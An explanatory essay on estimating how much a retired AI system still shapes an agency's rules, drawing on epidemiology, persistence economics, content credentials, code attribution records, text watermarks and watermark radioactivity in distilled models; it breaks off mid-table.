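Suppose that staff have written everything by hand since then, so no later model adds to the difference, and that the agency still has 1,000 procedures. Staff have replaced 200 of System A's procedures and kept the other 200, so the origin share is 20%. The comparison world lacks only 50 of the 200 that staff kept, because its own staff have had five more years to write their versions. But the agency's actual staff also wrote 30 new procedures by copying from System A's drafts, and the comparison world lacks those too.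 The counterfactual share is therefore (50 + 30) / 1,000, or 8%.

### Replacement, catching up and copying

The counterfactual share at time *t* depends on four quantities:

**counterfactual share = (D × m + C) / N**

*D* is the number of the system's own items still in use, *m* is the fraction of them that the comparison world lacks, *C* is the number of copies that the comparison world lacks, and *N* is the total number of items. At retirement, the share was (400 × 0.625 + 0) / 1,000. Five years later, it is (200 × 0.25 + 30) / 1,000.

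Replacement lowers D. If staff had replaced half of System A's procedures at random, about 125 of the 250 that the comparison world lacked would have survived. The comparison world's staff have since caught up on another 75, which lowers *m* and leaves 50. Copying raises C and brings the number back up to 80. The share can also fall without any of these changes if the agency writes more procedures and N grows, so it helps to report the number alongside the percentage.

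Some effects fade quickly after their cause stops. *Causal models in epidemiology* (Vineis and Kriebel, 2006) notes that the cancer risk of people who give up smoking approaches that of non-smokers after a few years. An AI system's effects can fade more slowly if staff copy its work. If System A's own procedures keep halving every five years, its origin share will be 2.5% twenty years after retirement. But if half of the replacements keep the old requirement, the number of procedures with System A's requirements halves only every ten years. If staff always copy the old requirement into the replacement, that number never falls, even after they have replaced every procedure that System A drafted.

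Neither share sets a limit on the other. After five years, 150 of System A's procedures count towards its origin share only, because the comparison world has them too. The 30 copies count towards its counterfactual share only, because staff wrote them. The counterfactual share is lower by (150 − 30) / 1,000, or 12 percentage points. Suppose that the agency then overhauls its rulebook, and by the tenth year more of its procedures are copies than originals:

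| | At retirement | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A's procedures in force | 400 | 200 | 40 |
| Of these, missing from the comparison world | 250 | 50 | 10 |
| Copies missing from the comparison world | 0 | 30 | 50 |
| Origin share | 40% | 20% | 4% |
| Counterfactual share | 25% | 8% | 6% |

An auditor who counted only System A's own procedures would overstate the difference it made in the fifth year and understate it in the tenth.

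### Changes that would have come later anyway

Many of the procedures that exist in both the actual agency and the comparison world would have appeared later in the comparison world. The distinction between excess and etiologic cases, developed by the epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins, covers this situation. In *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective*, Gatto and Campbell (2010) explain that an excess case is a case of disease that would not have occurred by the end of the study period without the exposure. An etiologic case is one in which the exposure was necessary for the disease to occur when it did, whether or not something else would have caused it later.

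Every excess case is also an etiologic case, but not every etiologic case is an excess case. Suppose a chemical makes a worker ill in year 3, and without it the worker would have fallen ill from another cause in year 7. This is an excess case if the study ends in year 5, but only an etiologic case if it ends in year 10. Dividing each count by the total number of cases gives the excess fraction and the etiologic fraction.

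The counterfactual share corresponds to the excess fraction, with today as the end of the study. After five years, System A's excess fraction is 8%. If System A brought into force earlier each of the 150 procedures that also exist in the comparison world, then all 200 of its surviving procedures and the 30 copies are etiologic cases, and the etiologic fraction is 23%. In this example, the etiologic fraction is larger than both the origin share and the counterfactual share because it includes everything that either of them counts.

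A system that only brought a change forward has a large share at first and none later. Imagine that a system drafts 100 of an agency's 1,000 procedures in one day, and that staff would otherwise have written the same 100 over the next five years, at 20 a year. After *t* years, its counterfactual share is:

**(100 − 20t) / 1,000, for t from 0 to 5**

The share starts at 10%, falls to 6% after two years and reaches zero after five. The etiologic fraction stays at 10% for as long as the 100 procedures remain in force. From the fifth year on, the two rulebooks match, although the agency had the procedures two and a half years early on average. The early start may still affect other outcomes. If one of the procedures prevented fatal accidents, some people are alive today because it came into force early.

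How soon the same change would have happened in the comparison world depends partly on what prompted it. Gatto and Campbell show that duplicate causes are more common when they share a component. In one of their models, an exposure causes disease only in people who have factor 1, while people who have both factors 2 and 3 become ill even without the exposure. If 40% of people have each factor, independently of the others, then 6.4% of exposed people have both causes of the disease. If the second cause instead requires factor 1 and one other factor, the figure is 16%. Similarly, a new law that led officials to ask System A for a draft would probably have led staff to write one themselves without System A. A procedure that System A suggested unprompted has no such shared trigger, so its effect is likely to last longer.

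### What counts and dates can establish

Researchers who compare exposed people with similar unexposed people can estimate the excess fraction, because they can count the cases in both groups at the end of the study. The etiologic fraction is harder to estimate, even with perfect records. Imagine two large groups of similar agencies, one with System A and one without it. Every agency eventually adopts the same rule:

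| | Half of the agencies adopt the rule in | The other half adopt it in |
|---|---|---|
| With System A | Year 1 | Year 3 |
| Without System A | Year 3 | Year 5 |

By year 6, every agency has the rule with or without System A, so the excess fraction is zero. The adoption dates are consistent with two accounts of what System A did. It may have moved half of the agencies from year 5 to year 1 and left the other half at year 3, in which case half of the adoptions are etiologic cases. Or it may have made every agency adopt the rule two years earlier, in which case all of them are.

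The average advance is two years under either account. Morfeld (2004), in *Years of Life Lost due to exposure*, proves a similar result for deaths. Researchers can use comparable groups to estimate the total years of life lost if the exposure never prolongs anyone's life. To divide that total by age at death or by cause of death, they need assumptions about how the exposure kills that the study's data cannot test. Morfeld credits the original argument to Robins and Greenland (1991). An investigator can therefore report how far System A brought a rule forward on average, but cannot say how many agencies it affected without assuming, for example, that it moved them all by the same amount.

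Nobody can observe the same case both with and without the exposure, so a single observation rarely shows what caused an outcome. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* (Höfler, 2005) gives one exception, a bullet in a victim's body that ballistic evidence matches to a particular gun. Even then, the victim could have died of heart failure at the moment of the shot, though an autopsy can check this.

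A complete drafting log identifies the 200 procedures that System A drafted, and dated drafts in staff folders can show whether anyone was about to issue the same text. Unlike most epidemiologists, the agency can therefore identify many of the etiologic cases individually, but it has to estimate the excess fraction by working out what staff would have written by now. The log would still miss the 30 copies unless staff had noted their sources.

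### Early choices that others build on

Catching up requires people in both worlds to eventually reach the same result. Lock-in can prevent this. An early choice keeps its effect because other people build on it, which makes it harder to change even if a better option is available.

*Persistence* (Voth 2020), a survey of research on how the distant past affects the present, cites an example from a study by Michaels and Rauch. After the Roman legions left Britain, its towns largely collapsed. When towns grew again in the Middle Ages, many were on new sites with good access to a river or the coast. French towns survived, and because nobody paid the one-off cost of moving them somewhere better, they stayed on their Roman sites. The Roman choice of sites therefore affected France for centuries after the empire had gone, while the collapse in Britain allowed people to choose again.

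Suppose System A introduced a five-level scale for rating licence applications, and staff would otherwise have chosen four levels. In the first month, changing the scale would have meant editing one document. Five years later, other procedures refer to the five levels, a database stores them as codes and a neighbouring agency uses them in its own forms. In the comparison world, similar procedures, codes and forms use four levels. Staff in both worlds have little reason to switch scales, so the difference lasts. It can even grow after System A is retired, because each new procedure that depends on the five levels also differs from its counterpart in the comparison world.

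A new database or a change in the law could force the agency to reconsider the scale, much as the collapse of British towns allowed later towns to grow on new sites. Voth says that researchers have yet to establish when persistence is strong and when it fades, so there is no standard rate of decline for a retired system's share. An investigator has to find out what depends on each of the system's choices and how hard it would be to change those choices.

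### Rules that people choose to keep

Suppose an official reviews one of System A's procedures, considers the alternatives and decides to keep it. One could argue that this decision ends the attribution to System A, because the official understood the procedure and could have repealed it, so it now remains in force by the official's choice. Courts sometimes reason similarly when they find that another person's free and informed act breaks the chain of causation. A practical argument for the same view is that if no later decision could end an attribution, investigators would have to trace the procedure back past System A to the people who wrote its training texts, and then to whoever had influenced them.

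Officials often keep rules they would never have introduced. Repealing a rule takes work, people may already rely on it, and an official who removes it may get the blame if something goes wrong. If a rule would never have been discussed without System A, an official's decision to keep it still depended on System A.

The counterfactual share depends on whether officials would have introduced a procedure if it had not already existed. If officials review 100 of a retired system's procedures and keep 90, but would have introduced only 30 of those themselves, the other 60 still count towards the system's share. If they would have introduced all 90, none count, because the same procedures would have been in place after the review without the system. Deciding to keep a procedure therefore doesn't by itself remove it from the counterfactual share. It doesn't change the origin share either, though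 the official now has to answer for the procedure.

A later decision can also create an effect that did not exist before. Voth describes research by Ochsner and Roesel on Austrian towns that had suffered during the Turkish advances on Vienna in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. These towns were no more right-wing than others during the twentieth century. In 2005, the far-right Freedom Party began to campaign against Turkey joining the European Union, and its support grew especially in those towns. Voth attributes this to politicians reviving a memory that had not been affecting votes, although a simple comparison of votes would suggest that hostility had lasted for centuries. On this account, the extra support depended on both the old attacks and the new campaign, so the share of the vote attributable to the attacks was close to zero for most of the twentieth century and then rose.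 A stopped AI system's share could rise in the same way if staff found its unused drafts in an archive and adopted them.

### The mining mita in Peru

*The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (Dell, 2010) is the best-known study that traces a present condition to an institution that has ended. The mita was a system of forced labour that Spain ran in Peru and Bolivia from 1573 to 1812. It required more than 200 indigenous communities inside a fixed boundary to send one-seventh of their adult men to work in silver and mercury mines, and exempted communities outside the boundary.

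Dell compares places close to the boundary, using a method called regression discontinuity. In simplified form, the equation is:

**outcome = constant + g × mita + smooth effect of location + controls + error**

The variable "mita" is 1 for districts inside the boundary and 0 for those outside it, so *g* measures any jump at the boundary. This jump is an effect of the mita only if everything else that matters changes gradually there. Much of the boundary follows a steep mountain edge where altitude and ethnicity change abruptly, so Dell uses only a stretch in southern Peru where they do not. Spanish tax records from 1572, the year before the mita began, show no significant difference in tax rates between the two sides.

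Dell estimates that the mita lowers household consumption in the affected districts today by around 25% and raises the rate of stunted growth in children by around 6 percentage points. About 40% of children in the region are stunted, so this implies a counterfactual share of roughly one in seven cases in those districts, nearly two centuries after the mita ended.

Dell also proposes why the effect lasted. Large landowners would have competed with the mines for workers, so Spanish policy restricted their estates (haciendas) in mita districts and favoured communal land. In one estimate, mita districts each had about 13 fewer haciendas in 1689 than districts outside the boundary. After the mita ended, the Peruvian government abolished communal tenure without giving peasants enforceable titles, and widespread land seizures and rebellions followed. Outside the boundary, landowners had secure property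 and the political connections to obtain roads. Peru broke up the haciendas in the 1970s, but the roads remain and help small farmers reach markets. People in mita districts had less education historically, and today they have poorer road connections and are more likely to be subsistence farmers. If Dell is right, the effect has outlasted both the mita and the difference in land ownership that first sustained it.

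Dell compares mita districts with exempt neighbours, not with a Peru that never had the mita. Seventeenth-century records from 29 districts suggest that people moved disproportionately from mita districts to exempt ones. If those who left were unusually skilled or healthy, their departure could have made the mita districts poorer and the exempt ones richer. Dell accepts that this could explain part of the effect but says the available data do not allow a proper test.

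### Patterns that noise can produce

A more general criticism is that standard tests may show a strong relationship between unrelated things because they treat neighbouring places as more independent than they are. Places near each other tend to be alike, and Kelly (2019), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, compares a map of incomes to a landscape of gentle hills. If a researcher lays a second, unrelated landscape over it, the hills of one will often line up with the hills or valleys of the other by chance. A boundary drawn across such a landscape will often have higher ground on one side.

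Kelly replaced household consumption near the mita boundary with random values that were similar over distances of about a third of the study area's width. In half of the regressions on these values, the difference across the boundary had a t-statistic above 7.5. A t-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and researchers usually treat anything above about 2 as significant. Dell's main estimates for consumption had t-statistics between 1 and 4.

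Voth, who has co-written studies that Kelly criticised, replied that Kelly had tested only the first and simplest regression in each paper. In a study of Protestantism and education in Prussia, random noise did better than the real explanatory variable 56% of the time in the simplest version, but only 1% of the time once Voth included all the original controls. Voth also objected to using noise as the outcome, as Kelly did for the mita, because other researchers' simulations suggested that this exaggerates the problem. In *Understanding Persistence*, Kelly then applied three checks for geographical trends to 25 studies and found the estimated effects typically fell by more than half.

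Conley and Kelly (2024), in a paper also called *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, answered the complaint about simple regressions by testing regressions with full controls from 30 studies. They also fitted their random noise to the real data. For the mita, the geographical pattern in consumption was much weaker than in Kelly's earlier simulation. Even so, the noise matched the strength of the original result about one time in eight, too often for the result to be significant by the usual standard of one in twenty.

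When Conley and Kelly added a simple geographical trend, the mita result's p-value rose from 0.001 to 0.321, and their full method gave 0.19. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no effect. Across all 30 studies, only two effects remained significant at the 5% level. Conley and Kelly stress that they are not trying to disprove individual studies, and that an effect may exist even when the data are too limited to detect it.

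Dell's own paper includes a very similar check, using a comparable trend in latitude and longitude. The estimated effect on consumption was still negative but not statistically significant in any of the three samples. Dell attributed this partly to the household survey, which covered only about a quarter of the districts. The dispute over consumption is therefore largely about how flexibly to model geography. Dell also reports simpler models based on distance, including distance to the silver mines at Potosí, which historians consider important for local trade. These give significant results, but the apparent effect of the mita could reflect a more complicated geographical pattern.

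The evidence on stunting is stronger. It comes from a census of schoolchildren's heights that covers far more districts, and most of Dell's estimates remain significant when the model of geography changes. Conley and Kelly tested one regression from each study. For the mita they used the household survey, so they did not test the stunting estimate, which similarity between neighbouring districts could also affect.

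Both sides now accept that the statistical problem is real. In *Testing and Correcting for Spatial Unit Roots in Regression Analysis*, Becker, Boll and Voth (2026) provide software that detects and corrects for an extreme form of geographical correlation, which they say can produce spurious results. They demonstrate the software on data other than the mita data.

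## Origin records and watermarks

Dell had to infer the mita's effect from differences between districts, because nothing about a poor household shows how much of its poverty comes from the old forced labour. An AI system can leave more direct evidence, because its developer can attach an origin record to each file, stating what produced it, or watermark the content with a statistical pattern that someone with the right key can detect. Long after the system has stopped, an auditor can use these records and watermarks to count how many of today's items came from it, and so estimate its origin share.

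An origin record can identify the exact model and the time of creation, but it is easy to lose when the file changes. A watermark stays in text that someone copies and pastes, but usually shows only that a particular developer's models were probably involved.

### How a Content Credential works

The main standard for origin records in images, audio and video comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that calls its records Content Credentials. Version 2.3 of the specification, from C2PA (2026), dates from January 5. Suppose that System A, the agency's retired model, also drew a flow chart for one of the procedures. Software that follows the standard would have made the credential in five steps:

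1. It writes assertions, which are statements about the file. One of them lists actions, such as the file's creation or a later edit.
2. It computes a hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one bit. Another assertion stores this code, which ties the credential to that exact file.
3. If the flow chart includes an older image, it adds an assertion that points to the image as an ingredient, along with any credential the image already has.
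4. It lists all the assertions in a claim, with a hash of each one. The claim also contains the name of the software that made it.
5. It signs the claim with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature against a certificate that identifies the signer.

imgkey, an unofficial guide to the standard, explains that if someone changes an assertion, its hash no longer matches the one in the claim and the check fails. A valid signature proves who made the statements and that nobody has altered them since, but the statements could still have been wrong from the start.

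An auditor can trace the flow chart to System A only if the software recorded enough detail. In imgkey's sample claim, the software is Adobe Photoshop 25.5.0, in which a person may use several AI models or none. According to Microsoft, images from the OpenAI models on its cloud have a credential whose certificate traces back to the Azure OpenAI service. The service offers more than one image model, so the auditor would also need the model's name.

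What survives depends on what people do with the file:

| What happens to the file | What happens to the credential |
|---|---|
| Someone makes an exact copy | It stays valid |
| Someone edits it in software that supports the standard | The software makes a new credential and can list the earlier version as an ingredient |
| Someone edits it in other software | The hash no longer matches, or the credential disappears |
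| Someone uploads it to a website | The website may keep the credential or strip it |
| Someone takes a screenshot | The new image has no credential |

Even software that supports the standard doesn't record every change. C2PA's implementation guidance recommends a new credential only at significant events, such as creating a file or exporting it from an editing program, because signing takes computing work and may require an online service.

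The standard also allows a soft binding, a fingerprint or watermark that survives moderate changes to an image. If the developer keeps copies of its credentials in a database, an auditor can use the fingerprint to find the credential for a file that has lost its own. The database also has to outlast the system. OpenAI announced in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) that it would add SynthID, a watermark from Google DeepMind, to images that already had Content Credentials. The watermark is more likely than the credential to survive a screenshot, but it contains less information.

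### Records for code

Content Credentials are of little use for code, because people copy and change it a few lines at a time. Most programmers track changes with Git, which saves each set of edits as a commit with a short message. A coding tool can end this message with a trailer, a standard line that lists the tool as a co-author. The trailer from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can include the model's name.

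A trailer in a commit message covers the whole commit, so it doesn't show which lines a person wrote. Line-level formats such as Agent Trace, which the coding-tool company Cursor proposed in January 2026, record this. Agent Trace links ranges of lines to a contributor, classed as human, AI, mixed or unknown, and can include an identifier for the exact model. With such records, an auditor could find the last commit that changed each line of today's code and work out what fraction a retired model wrote.

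How much of the current code an auditor attributes to a stopped model depends on how the auditor treats small edits. If a programmer renames a variable, Git credits the programmer with every line that contains the name, even though the model wrote the rest of each line. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (November 2026) found that human developers made 87.7% of the commits that modified code written by AI agents.

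Without any record, an auditor might try to use how long similar code lasts to estimate how much of a system's code remains. *Will It Survive?* (2026) followed 648,959 lines of code from 2,794 contributions to 215 open-source projects. It compared AI agents' code with people's code in the same projects by hazard ratio, the rate at which the agents' lines get modified divided by the rate for people's lines. A ratio below 1 means that the agents' lines last longer. People did not modify the agents' code any sooner than human code, although industry reports had suggested that AI-assisted code soon needs revision. For Devin, an autonomous coding agent, the ratio was 0.95, which was not a meaningful difference.

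The November study shows how much such results depend on the method. In its comparison within projects, code from assistants that worked under human supervision, mainly GitHub Copilot, had a hazard ratio of 0.717, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.477 to 0.921. If the ratio stays constant over time, it converts into a fraction of surviving lines:

**agent lines left = (human lines left) ^ (hazard ratio)**

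If half of the comparable human lines are still unmodified, about 61% of the assistants' lines would be too (0.5 ^ 0.717), with a range from 53% to 72%. For Devin, none of the study's 22 comparisons within projects found a difference, but only 31 projects contained code from both Devin and people. The design could detect only a ratio below 0.32 or above 3.13, so when half of the human lines remained unmodified, it could have missed a true share for Devin anywhere between 11% and 80%.

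These rates are too uncertain to replace a record for one retired system. A label such as Copilot also refers to a product that has run on several models, so even a precise rate would be an average over them.

### What labelling laws require

Several governments now require developers to mark what their systems generate, but most don't require the mark to identify the model:

| Rule | Content covered | What the mark has to identify |
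|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Text, images, audio, video | That AI generated or manipulated the content |
| China's 2025 labelling rules | Text, images, audio, video, virtual environments | That AI generated the content and, in a file's metadata, which provider's service it came from |
| California's AI Transparency Act | Images, audio, video | The provider, and the name and version of the system |

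The EU's duty took effect on August 2, 2026. Systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (2026). A voluntary code of practice sets out how providers can meet the duty. The European Commission judged the code adequate on July 8, according to Mondaq's *Commission Assesses Code Of Practice On Transparency Of AI-generated Content*, and about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of that month.

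The code relies on digitally signed metadata and imperceptible watermarks. According to ComplexDiscovery, a registry of fingerprints or logs is optional, but it could be the most useful part for a stopped system, since a log can show which model produced a text even after the text has lost its metadata. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that the code calls for watermarks only in text of at least 200 tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes), or roughly 150 words. Desmarais points out in *AI Text Watermarking May Not Be Able to Meet the E.U.’s New Rules* that no clear legal benchmark exists for how well a watermark has to work.

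According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025), China's standard specifies where a visible label must appear and what it must contain, down to its size or the speed of a voiceover. The metadata must also include a reference number for the content. An auditor with access to the provider's records could match this number to a model, but the label doesn't have to name one.

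California's act came into force on the same day as the EU's duty, according to CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow. The act applies to large providers and requires the details in the table as far as technically feasible. It would let an auditor trace System A's flow chart to a specific version, but not the 400 procedures, because it doesn't cover text. The United States has no federal requirement, according to CEPA, a policy institute.

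Watermarks don't help attribute text written before the marking began. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists Claude Opus 3, a model from 2024, among those whose output now has a watermark. Text that Opus 3 wrote before Anthropic added the watermark has none, and the company can't add one to copies in other people's files. A system that was permanently stopped before August 2026 may have left no marked text.

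### How a green-list watermark works

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token from a set of likely candidates. In the green-list method, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023, a secret key and the last few tokens determine how the vocabulary is split into a green list and a red list. The split looks random and changes from step to step. The model slightly raises the scores of the green tokens before it chooses, so the finished text contains more of them than chance would produce.

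To test a passage, a detector uses the key to rebuild the lists and counts the green tokens. It doesn't need the model, so the test still works after the model has gone. Let N be the number of tokens, K the number of green ones, and γ the fraction that would be green by chance. The detector calculates how far the count exceeds chance:

**z = (K − γN) / √(N × γ × (1 − γ))**

Suppose one of the agency's procedures has 200 tokens, and the detector counts 80 green ones. If a quarter of tokens are green by chance, an unmarked passage of that length would have 50 on average, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 6.1. The count is 30 above average, so the score is 30 / 6.1, or about 4.9. Fewer than three in a million such unmarked passages would contain 80 or more green tokens.

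Short passages are much harder to test. If 20 of 50 tokens are green, the proportion is the same but the score is only 2.4, and more than one in a hundred unmarked passages would score at least that high. Mixed authorship also weakens the evidence. If System A wrote half of the 200-token procedure and staff wrote the rest, the expected number of green tokens drops from 80 to 65, and the score is again 2.4.

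The calculation assumes that each token is an independent trial, which is doubtful for official documents full of stock phrases. The same preceding tokens always produce the same green list, so a phrase that happens to be green counts again each time it appears. Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, deal with this by counting each repeated sequence once. Some keys can still produce too many false alarms because they happen to favour common phrases, so they tried 50 keys for each setup, kept the best one and checked its false alarms on 1.5 million Wikipedia documents. An auditor should do a similar check on documents the agency wrote before it had any AI.

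Watermarks also need text that could acceptably be written in more than one way. Fernandez and colleagues had a model rephrase existing texts to add watermarks, and found that most methods worked well on books but poorly on code, which has to stay correct. For code, a trailer or line-level record is therefore usually better evidence than a watermark.

### SynthID and its use in 2026

SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, uses a tournament instead of lists. Practical Ecommerce describes how it chooses each token:

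1. The secret key and the most recent text produce a number called a seed.
2. The system draws several candidates from the model's usual choices and pairs them off.
3. The seed determines a score for each candidate. The higher score in each pair advances, and chance settles ties.
4. The winner of the last round becomes the next token.

The model generates the candidates, so the method doesn't introduce words the model couldn't have produced without it. A detector with the key can later recompute the scores and check whether the tokens in a text scored higher than expected by chance.

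Google uses SynthID-Text in its Gemini models and has released an open-source version, according to InfoQ (2026). Anthropic uses a variant for Claude, and by early December 2026 its list of supported models had 19 entries. OpenAI uses SynthID for images and audio but its own method, textGrain, for text. In October, it announced that it would watermark eligible ChatGPT text only in the EU, while developers elsewhere could turn watermarking on for some models. An auditor could therefore find watermarks in documents from a company's Berlin office but none in those from its Toronto office, even if both had used the same model equally.

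A watermark may not be specific enough to identify one stopped system. With its key, Anthropic can estimate only how likely it is that Claude wrote part of a text, according to the company's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026). A developer could give every model its own key, which would let an auditor tell a retired model from its successors. If the models share a key, the auditor has to rely on document dates, which show which model wrote a text only if the models were never in use at the same time.

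The watermark also depends on who chose the words, not on who had the ideas. If staff write a procedure and Claude translates it, the translation has a full watermark because Claude chose every word. If Claude only corrects the grammar, it may change too few words for the watermark to be detectable. An auditor who counts watermarked documents will therefore include some whose content came entirely from staff, and should say so when reporting the origin share.

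### Correcting for detector errors

A detector misses some marked texts and flags some unmarked ones, so the fraction it flags is not the fraction the AI system wrote. In OpenAI's tests, reported by Search Engine Journal, textGrain's detector had a target of 1% false positives. On subjects such as psychology, it recognised roughly 80% of marked passages that were 200 tokens long and 95% of those twice that length, but it was much less successful for mathematics.

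Suppose that an agency has lost its drafting log, and a detector with 80% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate flags 12% of its documents. If *p* is the true fraction with a watermark, then:

**fraction flagged = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × false positive rate**

Solving for *p* gives:

**p = (fraction flagged − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)**

The estimated share of documents with a watermark is (0.12 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01), or about 13.9%, which is about 139 out of 1,000. The detector finds 111 of them, misses 28 and wrongly flags 9 others. If the 1,000 documents are a random sample from a larger archive, sampling error adds an uncertainty of about 2.5 percentage points either way.

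The correction improves the estimate for the whole archive but doesn't show which 9 flags are wrong. False positives matter most when the system wrote very little. If the detector flags only 1.5% of the documents, the corrected estimate is 0.6%, and about two-thirds of the flags are false. An error of half a percentage point in the assumed false positive rate could then reduce the estimate to zero.

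Sensitivity is usually harder to establish because it depends on how much people edited the text. OpenAI also tested 400-token passages after replacing some words with synonyms. If the false positive rate stays at 1% and the detector again flags 12% of the documents, the three results give very different shares:

| Words replaced with synonyms | Sensitivity | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 12.1% |
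| 10% | 66% | 16.9% |
| 25% | 17% | 68.8% |

An auditor who doesn't know how heavily staff edited the system's drafts could defend any of these figures. To choose between them, the auditor needs to measure the detector's sensitivity on documents of known origin that staff edited in the usual way. Such documents are easy to collect while the system is running but may be impossible to find ten years later.

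The estimate also covers only text from the period when the watermark was on. If a developer added the watermark halfway through System A's working life, and equal amounts of text survive from each half, the auditor has to double the 13.9% to about 28%. People can also deliberately remove watermarks, which lowers the count further.

### Who keeps the key

Detecting a watermark requires the key, the rule for splitting text into tokens and the settings that the developer used. If these are lost, the pattern remains in the text but nobody can find it. System A's procedures could stay in force for decades, so someone has to keep the key and a working detector after the system is stopped, and perhaps after the company that built it has closed.

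For now, developers hold the keys and decide who may use the detectors. Anthropic gives access to organisations such as regulators, law enforcement, news media and independent researchers. OpenAI approves researchers and expert organisations, at first case by case. Publishing the keys would be risky because anyone with a green-list key can write text that passes the test, and could make new documents look like the work of a system that stopped years ago.

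*DHMark* (2026) describes a better arrangement, public verifiability, in which outsiders can check a watermark but only authorised issuers can create one. Its own method removes the dependence on one company's secret key, but it relies on a registry that somebody still has to maintain after the system stops.

The EU's code of practice offers a partial solution. According to Freshfields, a law firm, providers must keep a means of detection available and make their watermark detectors work together by February 2, 2027. They can meet this deadline by forwarding queries to each company's own detector, or by sharing one run by a consortium. For a stopped system, a shared detector is safer if the consortium holds the keys itself, because a forwarded query goes unanswered once the company has closed. A regulator or a public archive could also keep a sealed copy of each key. Perez's survey of governance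 instruments suggests that few operators have to plan for this.

Origin records have a milder form of the same problem because signing certificates expire. An auditor needs a trusted timestamp to show that the software signed the claim while its certificate was still valid.

### Identifying a model by its style

Most older AI text has no mark, so researchers look for unintended traces. Anthropic mentions that AI models often use the word "quietly" and sentences of the form "this isn't X, it's Y". Kobak and colleagues (2025) compared the vocabulary of biomedical abstracts from 2024 with that of earlier years and estimated that people had used language models on at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts.

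That figure is for all language models together. Several popular ones overuse the same words, so the method can show that AI changed the abstracts but not which system did. If one of those models had since been withdrawn, its share could be almost anything from zero to 13.5%. Sales figures or usage logs could narrow the range, but only if we assume that scientists chose models in the same proportions as other customers.

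Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognise which of five chatbots had written a text. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Much of the difference between the chatbots was in their choice of words, and the classifier could still tell them apart after another model had rephrased or translated their answers.

This is strong evidence that models have recognisable styles, but the test was easier than an auditor's task. The classifier only had to choose among five models, one of which had written each text. In an archive, the author could be a sixth model, a person, or a person who had edited a model's draft.

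Even among five models, a classifier with high overall accuracy can be unreliable when it attributes texts to a model that wrote very few of them. Suppose a retired model wrote 2% of the texts and the classifier's errors are spread evenly over the wrong answers. The classifier would correctly assign 1.94% of all texts to the retired model and wrongly assign it another 0.71%, so more than a quarter of the texts attributed to that model would be by other models. The auditor can correct the total with the same formula as for a watermark, as long as the error rates from the test still hold for the archive.

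Stylistic differences between models may not last, since a successor may write much like the model it replaced, particularly if it learned from that model's output. Training a classifier to detect these differences also requires many samples of the retired model's writing, and nobody can generate more after the model has stopped. A developer that wants to be able to train one later should save a large and varied sample before the shutdown, including drafts that people later edited.

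### Effects that leave no mark

If every procedure System A drafted has a mark that an auditor can read without error, a count of the marks five years after the system's retirement gives the correct origin share, 20%. In the 30 procedures that staff copied from System A's drafts, a watermark may survive where staff pasted in whole paragraphs, but a detector will not find one where they kept the requirements and wrote their own sentences.

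A system's influence through people mostly carries no watermark. Someone who learned from System A to begin every procedure with a list of exceptions will keep doing so in unmarked text, and may also use words in conversation that the system used often. Training a later model on watermarked text, however, can leave a detectable trace in that model, which is known as radioactivity.

The marks also contain no information about substitution. All 200 surviving procedures have the same kind of mark, so even a perfect detector could not identify the 50 that are missing from the comparison world. To identify them, the auditor needs other evidence, such as the rulebooks of similar agencies that never used the system.

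## Tracing a stopped system's influence into later AI models

Suppose the agency replaces System A with a newer model, which its developer trained partly on procedures System A had drafted. The newer model opens 40% of its drafts with a list of exceptions, as System A used to. The origin records on those drafts name only the newer model, so an auditor who counts only the procedures System A drafted will miss this influence.

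Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The model that supplies the outputs is the teacher, and the model that learns from them is the student. To trace System A into a student, an auditor has to establish two things:

- Exposure: did the developer train the student on System A's outputs?
- Difference: how would the student behave if the developer had not?

Even when a newer model was certainly exposed to System A's output, the exposure may have made little difference. If the newer model opens 40% of its drafts with a list of exceptions, but would have opened 34% that way without System A because it also learned from a rival's drafts that do the same, System A's counterfactual share of the habit is (40 − 34) / 40, or 15%. If the figure without System A would have been only 10%, the share is 75%.

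Testing whether a newer model was exposed to System A mostly depends on what System A's developer has kept, such as a watermark key. Estimating how much difference that exposure made depends on the newer model's training records.

### Traces of a watermark in a student

A student model trained on a teacher model's text with a green-list watermark acquires a weak form of the teacher's preference for green tokens. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) developed a test for this preference in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*.

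Running an ordinary watermark detector on the student's text rarely works. The green list changes with the preceding tokens, so the student can have learned the preference only after sequences that occurred in its training data, and its ordinary writing contains few of them. The test concentrates on these sequences:

1. The investigator collects watermarked text from the teacher. The exact text that the student's developer used is best, but other watermarked text of the same kind also works.
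2. The investigator feeds this text to the student and records which token the student predicts at each position.
3. The key shows which tokens were green at each position, so the investigator can check each prediction.
4. The investigator skips any combination of tokens that has already counted once, and any position whose preceding tokens appeared earlier in the passage.
5. The investigator compares the number of green predictions with the number that chance would produce.

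The precautions in step 4 are essential because a model can copy green tokens from its input. When Sander and colleagues skipped repeated combinations but took no other precaution, one version of the test gave an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰ for a student whose training data contained no watermarked text.

In their main experiment, a Llama 2 chat model wrote 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens in total. They then trained an older Llama model on mixtures with different proportions of watermarked text. The results depended on how much of the student's training data had a watermark and on what the investigator could see:

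| The investigator has | Student's token probabilities | Only the student's written answers |
|---|---|---|
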